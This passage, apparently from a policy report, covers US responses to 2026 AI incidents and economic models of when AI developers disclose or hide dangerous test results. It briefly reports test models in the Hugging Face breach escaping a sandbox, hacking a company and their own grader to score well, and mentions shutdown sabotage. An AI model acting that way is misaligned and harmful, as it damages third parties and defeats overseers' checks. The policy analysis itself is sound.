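Trump answered the first essay on 14 September in social media posts. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax, and blamed the backlash on a conspiracy by China. He was less absolute on the phone to a technology conference the same day. CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax* reports that he said "we have to be a little bit careful" but that this did not mean stopping an industry. Eight days later he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

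The posts also claimed that the administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that it had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This presumably referred to June, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. A president who can already stop a model by sending a letter has less reason to want a statute, especially one setting out when he may do so and what evidence he needs.

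On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Controls on each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
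2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the company's board that receives all the reports.

Under the accord, companies are also supposed to ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. The summer's disclosures evidently influenced the text, but it created no legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Musk said companies would be "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

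AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the accord has no deadlines or penalties and that every frontier developer already had safety teams and outside evaluations. Amodei and Altman had publicly asked for more, so the accord let them show progress without getting what they said was necessary. The accord left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

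Officials did use existing powers. AI Central reports that on 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contained their agents and reported incidents. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei praised in his second essay. But neither the investigation nor the hotline limits what a developer may train or release.

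### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed measures ranging from incident reports to a permanent ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports where most of the bills stood in late November, and Sanders and Casar summarise their own bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect employees who report dangers | In a House committee since May 2025, with no vote there |
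| AI Kill Switch Act | Require incident reports within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Introduced on 23 July; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency has rules in place | Introduced on 23 September; its sponsors were still seeking support on 30 November |

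In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was also working with Democrats on a bill to address the most catastrophic risks, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest connection to a disclosure. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, so quickly that they may already have had a draft. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would keep control of the switch but would have to obey an emergency order. Officials could issue one if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might begin by cutting the model's computing power or disabling one of its abilities.

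But the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to outsiders and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, while one of the models involved was an internal model with no customers. Lawmakers who respond to an incident within days have little time to check whether their bill would have prevented it.

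Sanders, an independent senator, and Casar, a Democrat in the House, would go much further. Their bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition might already cover some frontier models, depending on how a court read "broad". People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder bills.

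On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court could in principle order a halt without any new law, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to apply a law about business conduct to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

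### What the companies did on their own

No government ordered the pauses that took place. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause can't have delayed the company's products for long, because GPT-6 Astra was in public use by 12 September. On 28 September OpenAI held back its next model, Astra 6.1, after it fell short of safety standards in internal tests. OpenAI also delayed selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety.

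Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and the model's alignment, or how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

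Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics were more struck by Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that two weeks is hopelessly short given the danger. Amodei himself wants Congress to impose a minimum of 60 days, more than four times as long. He could reply that a company that waits 60 days while its rivals don't will lose its lead, which is his argument for a law. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

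These delays may have made the developers' warnings more believable, but none of the delays is binding. Diario TI reports that Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company could drop them in January without breaking any law.

### China and economic growth

Trump and his allies most often cited competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*. Competition is a good explanation for their opposition to a pause, which would stop American companies while Chinese ones continued. But it poorly explains why they passed no law on incident reporting, since a developer that has to report an accident to the government within 15 days loses hardly any time.

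Opponents may have feared that a small duty would grow into a large one, a worry David Sacks had relayed from the industry in May. If that was their reasoning, competition with China would be a reason to oppose any first step, however little it required. But the administration took Fable offline in June despite that competition, so it was willing to accept some competitive disadvantage when it chose the target and terms itself.

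AI had also become important to the American economy. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) write in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that investment in data centres had sped up growth and raised share prices, which lifted spending by richer Americans. Trump praised the executives at the September meeting for "unbelievable growth". A government that expects voters to judge it on the economy has a reason to avoid anything that might frighten investors.

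It is hard to tell how much the cost to investors mattered separately from China, since Trump usually gives both reasons together. An enforceable agreement with China to slow down equally would help show this, because it would remove the fear of losing the race but not the cost to investors. Investors may also be less easily frightened than politicians assume. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced its delay and called for regulation, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. This is weak evidence because it covers one company on one day, and a mandatory pause for the whole industry could have a very different effect.

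### Loss of control or careless testing?

Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach had shown. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words such as "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that they lead people to confuse autonomy with a badly designed reward, when the AI had been told to do the task and given the access to do it. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run such tests. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system had done what it was directed to do.

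Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He found the incident alarming because no human attacker was involved and the models hacked a company simply as the easiest way to get a good exam result.

OpenAI's careless test gave the models the opportunity to misbehave, but it doesn't fully explain what they did. Khlaaf is right that OpenAI set up much of what went wrong. It asked the models to hack, weakened their refusals and relied on a sandbox that failed. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

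This disagreement probably isn't why Congress failed to act, because careless testing is itself a common reason for regulation. The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 required biologists to contain their experiments even though nobody had shown that the altered bacteria were dangerous. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat in the House, wanted comparable rules for AI. In August he pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add containment rules to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

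The dispute matters more for what kind of law Congress should write. People who blame the sandbox will want testing standards, while people who blame the models will want a way to shut them down or a limit on their capabilities. The dispute may also have helped opponents of a law. Trump's posts attacked the prediction that AI would destroy humanity, and that prediction is much easier to dismiss than a break-in that the company responsible had confirmed.

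### Lobbying and the lack of an agreed bill

The technology industry lobbied for preemption, meaning a federal law that would replace state AI laws with one national set of rules, but it hasn't been very successful. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it. But blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, so the industry may still have been strong enough to stop federal laws it opposed.

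Lobbying also makes the developers' public appeals harder to interpret. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of Amodei's second essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. According to Common Dreams (2026), Bullock said the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. In his essay, Amodei proposes much wider powers to block models and says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. If Bullock's account is right, Anthropic made two different requests to Congress within two months.

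The supporters of regulation didn't agree on what to ask for either. After Amodei's first essay, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted GPT-6 Astra off the market if OpenAI couldn't guarantee its safety, and Lieu asked Amodei to certify that he could turn his models off. All three responded on the same day (ANI, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). Gonzalez wrote the day before that there was little consensus on how to control the technology (*AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, 2026).

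Even the fairly modest FRONTIER Act met disagreement over whether it should override state laws. As introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, it would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the three areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan proposed making it a "floor" that states could exceed. Under her version, California could require developers to report an incident within three days even if the federal law allowed 15, whereas the original bill would override California's rule. Lieu had already said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

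Whether the federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws is difficult to settle because either choice would take away one side's main reason for supporting the bill. Companies mainly want Congress to free them from following many different state laws, which a floor wouldn't do. A ceiling would override state protections that many Democrats consider stronger than anything Congress is likely to pass. Trahan had released only a summary of her changes by late November, so there was no final text to vote on.

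### Too little time?

The calendar helps explain why nothing passed before the November elections. The House was due to leave Washington on 17 September and stay away through October, so it had less than two weeks to act after Coxon's resignation. But Congress had passed the Patriot Act within weeks by drawing on existing proposals, and the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills had been available since July 2026. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up the AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Johnson had the power to keep the House in session but argued against doing so, so the shortage of time was partly a result of opposition to a law.

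Trump's opposition and the lack of an agreed bill were the main reasons there was no federal law. Either might have been enough to prevent one. Trump could veto any bill Congress passed, and even if he changed his mind, Congress hadn't finished writing a bill.

The Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that from January the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. That suggests voters cared more about AI than The Argument's spring survey had indicated. But the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

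In early December Congress was paying more attention to chips than to models. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The scandal had led members of both parties to push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Such controls would slow China's developers without restricting American ones. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats might get some help from sceptical Republicans in 2027 but will still struggle. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' authority.

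Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January. After that, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and at least 11 to override a veto. A bill limited to incident reporting would best test the explanations for the lack of a federal law, because it would cost developers little and barely slow them down. If Trump vetoed such a bill, neither the legislative calendar nor fear of losing to China would convincingly explain its failure.

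## When does a developer gain by disclosing, and when by concealing?

A developer gains by disclosing a dangerous test result only if outsiders would otherwise assume something worse. Economists argued in the early 1980s that this should normally be the case, because a suspicious audience treats silence as an admission. In practice, developers keep a good deal to themselves. They can often do so safely because outsiders don't know which tests they have run, and officials seldom penalise a company for saying nothing. This reasoning applies to evidence that outsiders can check, such as a test they can repeat, and not to a chief executive's warnings about the future.

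### Silence as an admission

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible customer would wonder what the salesman had left out. Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, had each argued in 1981 that such suspicion pushes companies to disclose. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises their argument, rational consumers infer the worst about a company that doesn't reveal its product's quality, so the company has an overriding reason to reveal it.

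The argument applies to danger as well as quality. Suppose every developer tests its newest model and learns its danger, d, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). A regulator then imposes a burden on each developer, such as delays or compulsory safeguards, equal to the danger it expects from that developer's model. Developers can publish their results or stay silent, but they can't falsify them.

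If nobody publishes, the regulator expects a danger of 0.5 from everyone. Every developer below 0.5, such as one with d = 0.3, would then gain by publishing. Once they have published, the regulator knows that the silent developers lie between 0.5 and 1, so it expects 0.75 from them. Now everyone below 0.75 gains by publishing, which raises the expected danger of the rest to 0.875. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with d = 1 has no reason to publish.

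If unravelling worked perfectly, governments would hardly need reporting laws. A developer whose model scored 0.9 would publish that result even though it would bring heavy regulation, because silence would bring slightly heavier regulation.

### When disclosure is costly

Publishing usually has drawbacks for a developer, which may have to pay an outside auditor or reveal methods that help its rivals. Let c be the total size of these drawbacks, measured on the same scale as the regulator's burden, and let t be the level of danger at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

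If that developer publishes, it bears t + c. If it stays silent, the regulator assumes that its model lies somewhere between t and 1, and imposes the average, (1 + t)/2. Setting the two equal gives

t + c = (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c.

Developers stay silent if their danger level d is above 1 − 2c, where c is the burden that publishing itself adds. With c = 0.1, the most dangerous fifth, those above 0.8, stay silent, and the regulator imposes a burden of 0.9 on each of them. A developer at 0.7 publishes because it then bears 0.8 instead of 0.9, while one at 0.95 stays silent because it would bear 1.05 if it published. Once c reaches 0.5, no developer publishes.

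The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia introduced this kind of model in 1983. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, solves the reverse of the example, in which a company wants to look valuable and reveals only news better than 2c. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lectures at Duke University, solves the model for a bell-shaped distribution, where the outcome depends on the cost relative to the spread of possible values. The spread matters in our example too. If danger ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a cost of 0.1 would keep only the most dangerous tenth of developers silent. Wide uncertainty about what a model can do therefore encourages disclosure, because outsiders may assume that a silent developer's model is much more dangerous than it is.

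The regulator in this example is right on average about the silent developers, but it can't tell them apart. Suppose it would shut down any model with an expected danger above 0.95. It would never shut one down, because published results stop at 0.8 and it rates every silent developer's model at 0.9. So a small cost of disclosure can keep developers from publishing the evidence that would lead to the most severe restrictions, even though the regulator knows that someone is hiding it.

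### When nobody knows whether the developer has tested

Managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't reduce their company's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) proposes that they do so because outsiders can't be sure they have any information to withhold.

Suppose a developer has evidence about its model's danger only with probability q, and that publishing is free. A developer without evidence has to stay silent, since it can't prove that it never ran a test. A developer with evidence stays silent if its danger is above some level t. To find t, start with everyone who is silent:

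- A share 1 − q of all developers have no evidence. Their average danger is 1/2.
- A share q(1 − t) have evidence and conceal it. Their average danger is (1 + t)/2.

The regulator can't distinguish between them, so it imposes their combined average:

[(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)] = (1 − qt²) ÷ [2(1 − qt)].

A developer with danger t must be indifferent between this burden and t itself. Setting them equal and rearranging gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

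t = (1 − √(1 − q))/q.

When q = 0.75, t is 2/3. Out of 100 developers, 75 have evidence and 25 of those conceal it. The remaining 25 have no evidence. The average danger is 5/6 among the concealers and 1/2 among the developers without evidence, so the regulator expects a silent developer's danger to be 2/3. A developer whose danger is 2/3 is therefore indifferent between disclosing and concealing.

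| Chance that a developer has evidence (q) | Danger above which it conceals (t) | Share of informed developers who conceal |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 | None |

When more developers skip testing, silence looks less suspicious, so developers with alarming results can conceal them more easily. This concealment harms developers who really have no evidence. At q = 0.75 they bear a burden of 0.67, although their average danger is 0.5.

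A good reputation can have a similar effect. Jiang shows that when investors start with a better opinion of a company, they also interpret its silence more favorably, and the company discloses less. A developer known for its caution may therefore be able to withhold results that a distrusted rival would have to publish.

Internal models probably make the problem worse. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how developers use them. When a developer reports nothing about an internal model, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a result, hasn't run the test or hasn't built such a model. A register of large training runs would remove some of this doubt even if it contained no test results.

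### Choosing not to know

In Dye's model, testing never hurts a developer that is free to hide the result, and it can help, so avoiding tests in order to stay silent honestly would be a mistake. With q = 0.75, a developer that has not tested its model bears a burden of 2/3. If it tested secretly, it could publish any result below 2/3 and hide the rest, which would lower its average burden to 4/9.

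The incentive changes if the law makes developers publish every result but doesn't make them test. The regulator then knows that a silent developer hasn't tested, and imposes the overall average burden of 1/2. A developer that tests also faces an average burden of 1/2, but risks a much higher one. If it dislikes risk, or has to pay anything for the test, it will prefer not to test. In the example, such a law could reduce the number of published results from 50 in 100 to none. Kolt and colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned that compulsory disclosure could deter rigorous testing.

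Courts can create the same incentive without a disclosure law, because people who sue a company can often obtain its internal records. A test result that predicted an accident would help show that the company knew about the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress documentation of dangers unless someone requires them to keep it and examines it. The paper proposes making this documentation compulsory. If every developer has to run and record certain tests, q rises towards 1 and a missing result looks suspicious again.

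A developer of frontier models can't stay ignorant of everything its models can do, though. To sell a model, it needs to know how well the model writes software, and from that it learns much of what it needs to know about the model's ability to hack. Strategic ignorance is easier when a test has no commercial use, such as a test of whether a model would sabotage an attempt to shut it down.

### One message, two audiences

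A developer wants to look capable as well as harmless, because customers and investors want capable models. But the same capabilities alarm regulators. For example, a bank will pay for a model that can find flaws in any operating system, but a security agency may want it off the market.

Suijs describes Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model of a similar conflict. A company can reveal its value to the financial market, but an "opponent", such as a competitor, also sees the disclosure and will take action that harms the company if the value seems high enough. The opponent can also be a regulator. Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and is worth that amount to the developer once investors believe in it. The regulator intervenes if it believes the capability is at least 0.7, and intervention reduces that value by 0.5.

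In one stable outcome, developers stay silent if their capability is below 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9, and publish otherwise. The average capability of the silent developers is then 0.4, so investors value them at 0.4 and the regulator doesn't act. A developer at 0.6 publishes because investors would otherwise value it at only 0.4. A developer at 0.8 stays silent because publishing would lead to regulation and leave it with only 0.3. A developer at 0.95 publishes because it keeps 0.45 even after regulation.

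Full disclosure can also be a stable outcome. If everybody else published, investors would assume that a silent developer's model was worthless, so even a developer at 0.7 would rather publish and keep 0.2. Suijs shows that full disclosure is always possible in Wagenhofer's model but becomes impossible once publishing has any fixed cost. So the theory allows for developers in the middle of the range to conceal, but doesn't establish that they do. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos is what one would expect from a developer at the top of the range, whose model was so capable that it attracted customers despite the alarm it caused.

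*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by the economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng of their own model, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about the most capable developers. In the model, a company doesn't know what its audience wants. The buyer of its securities may like or dislike risk, or the audience may be a regulator. An extreme result would please one audience greatly and appal another, so a risk-averse company stays silent. Companies with middling results disclose them because no audience will react very strongly.

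Bond and Zeng cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, while middling ones are the most likely. People already know which schools are at the top, so those schools may have less need to advertise. But even a famous AI developer has to show people what its new model can do.

Which model fits AI better depends on how predictable the government is. If developers know roughly what regulation will cost them, the most capable can accept it as a business expense. In 2026 they couldn't know, since the US government forced Fable 5 offline ten days after promising a voluntary scheme. After that, a cautious developer with an exceptional AI system might reasonably decide to say less. Clear rules about what leads to restriction could therefore increase disclosure, even if the rules were strict.

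*Not Only What But also When*, another model of voluntary disclosure, predicts that managers disclose earlier when they care more about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue shares. A developer preparing to go public therefore has a reason to announce new capabilities quickly. It has less reason to announce dangers, unless investors think that caution makes the company more valuable.

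Developers can partly avoid the conflict by telling different audiences different things. A company can publish benchmark scores for customers and brief officials in private, or report that a model is excellent at programming without mentioning what it did when a test environment failed. The disclosure models rule this out by assuming that the company has a single number to reveal or conceal. There is no agreed number for the danger of AI (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Experts disagree on how to model the risks, and the rules that call for risk assessments leave most of the method undefined. Even if a developer has to publish an assessment, it can choose the method that makes its model look safest.

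### Do audiences punish silence?

Unravelling requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from missing information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how 330 people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. The tasks were to judge whether photographs showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake, with ten decisions of each kind. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and "lemons" 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

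Some groups saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which exposed most lemons, though a third of them had a high score. A final group, with nine lemons and one good system, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty.

The partial label didn't make people delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems. They gained the equivalent of 1.2 extra correct answers out of ten when three systems were lemons and 0.8 when six were. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests even incomplete disclosure can help, though less so in a market where most products are bad.

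People who saw no labels misjudged the number of lemons in the market. They overestimated it when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and they improved little with practice. If the public behaves the same way, developers can most easily stay silent without raising suspicion when most models are dangerous, which is when suspicion would be most useful.

Disclosure didn't lead people to rely fully on the good systems either. People who could identify a good system with certainty still delegated only 58% of their decisions, which cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned. A developer that spends money proving its model is good may therefore win fewer customers than the theory assumes. But Erlei and colleagues decided what participants saw, so no seller had to choose whether to disclose. The participants were also ordinary users risking small sums,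 and a regulator with expert staff might be much more suspicious.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes how an AI company can win users with signs of trustworthiness, such as a confident and flattering chatbot, instead of information they can check. Where that works, the company has little reason to pay for such information.

A regulator also needs the power to act on its suspicions. In the worked examples, the regulator imposed a burden on silent developers based on its best guess. American officials can't usually do that without a licensing power. If developers face no burden for staying silent, every developer with bad news will conceal it. Openness can even count against a developer, as Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks did in June 2026. The most effective way to restore unravelling might be to bar developers from releasing a model until they have published specified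 results.

### How much do developers reveal?

The best long-running measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how many of 100 items of information they publish about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

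The fall from 58 to 40 points overstates the change in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced many of the items and made others harder to satisfy. They also added companies that had never taken part, including xAI and Midjourney. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives a similar warning.

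Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, though the new items affected these scores too. Neither Anthropic nor Mistral submitted a report for 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves. The clearest evidence of a decline is information that a company used to disclose but no longer does. Even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

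Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ended up in the middle of the transparency ranking. This doesn't look like unravelling, in which audiences punish silence and each company therefore wants to distinguish itself from the one below it. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for more documents than consumers do. None of the three is a leading frontier developer, so they may also have fewer alarming capabilities to conceal.

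Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests. This benefits companies because a high score attracts customers even if nobody can check it. Companies reveal least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Copyright law gives them a good reason to keep quiet about training data. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle one case brought by authors.

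But the drawbacks of disclosure can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and those that did revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. The companies could evidently have published this information earlier, but they didn't until the researchers asked for it and promised to publish a ranking.

The index measures general openness, so a company could score well on it while hiding its most dangerous test result. Evidence about missing safety information is more scattered. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier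 model. That explanation may have been true, but Dye's model depends on silence having innocent explanations of this kind.

Some 2026 disclosures were also incomplete at first, including Anthropic's about the Fable jailbreak and OpenAI's about the Hugging Face breach. A company may publish before it has finished investigating, so neither case proves deliberate concealment. Haste could also explain why a safety report comes out after the product. To distinguish haste from strategy, researchers could check whether reports on models that turned out to be dangerous came later or omitted more than reports on other models.

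Developers have also been weakening their voluntary commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, which gave no company more than a C+. The institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted earlier commitments. A developer that lowers its own standard can still truthfully report that its models meet the new one.

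### What changes the calculation

Developers have less reason to conceal a result if it may be discovered. In the example where 75% of developers have evidence, suppose that one concealed result in five comes to light, and that a developer who is found out bears the model's true danger plus a penalty of 0.5. The level of danger above which developers conceal then rises from 0.67 to about 0.76, and the share of informed developers who conceal falls from a third to about a quarter. The effect is partly offset because silence looks less suspicious when fewer developers hide bad results, which makes hiding more attractive to the rest.

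Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) likewise find, in a model of leaks, that some managers disclose information to pre-empt a leak. An employee, a customer such as Amazon, or the victim of an accident could reveal what an AI developer conceals. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes this more likely, and so would protection for outside researchers who risk losing their accounts, or being sued, for probing a model's safeguards. California's law on frontier AI also requires large developers to offer employees an anonymous internal channel for their concerns, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes. This may keep some complaints inside the company, but it makes it much harder for managers to say later that they didn't know. Cruise's experience suggests that the penalty for giving an incomplete account of an accident can exceed the penalty for the accident itself.

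Rivals' disclosures matter for a similar reason. Jiang notes that companies are more likely to release bad news after others in their industry do, so bad news tends to come in clusters. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, for example, three rivals disclosed similar incidents within about two months. Once one developer had found such an incident, outsiders had more reason to think the others had too, and silence became harder to explain. The report may also have prompted the rivals to search their records for incidents they had missed, in which case it led to new evidence as well as releasing what already existed.

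Legal liability encourages a developer to disclose a danger if it would have to pay more for concealing it, but discourages disclosure if the report would mainly supply evidence for lawsuits. Aviation offers a compromise. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that didn't cause an accident if the person reports them within ten days. A similar system for AI could prevent courts and regulators from using a developer's report against it, while leaving it liable for harm proved by other evidence.

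In the example with costly disclosure, a protection that cut the cost from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut the share of silent developers from a fifth to a tenth. But such a protection could easily go too far. If reporting a danger protected a developer from all regulation of that danger, developers would gladly report everything, and officials could do nothing about what they learned. A useful protection has to cover the act of reporting and still let officials regulate the model.

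Finally, developers may disclose to avoid a law that would make them disclose more. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for an investor's money while a regulator considers setting a minimum standard of disclosure. Setting the standard is costly, so the firms can usually prevent it by disclosing just enough that it is no longer worth the cost. The less the standard costs to set, the more they have to disclose. Similarly, in the early 1990s, American companies revealed more about their environmental liabilities under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission. They still revealed too little, and further rules followed in 1996.

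In many cases, two firms can avoid regulation only if one discloses more than the other. The firm that discloses less still benefits, so each wants the other to disclose more, and they may fail to prevent regulation. Frontier developers face this problem with any voluntary standard. If Anthropic and OpenAI published enough to persuade Congress that it needn't legislate, xAI would escape regulation too, even if it published nothing.

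## Are developers' warnings about their own systems credible?

Developers' claims about what their models can already do have held up fairly well when outsiders examined them. Their warnings about future models are harder to judge, because nobody can test those models yet and the companies may profit from the alarm. The companies' record on regulation is mixed. Anthropic has mostly backed rules that would bind it, while OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against strict rules and later asked for limits himself.

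### What outsiders can check

In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks that AI had found on two cryptographic methods. One broke a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in a few hours. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such a result is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The other result, a subtle speedup in attacking the widely used AES cipher, is harder to confirm, and a computer-checked proof helps only if it proves the right theorem.

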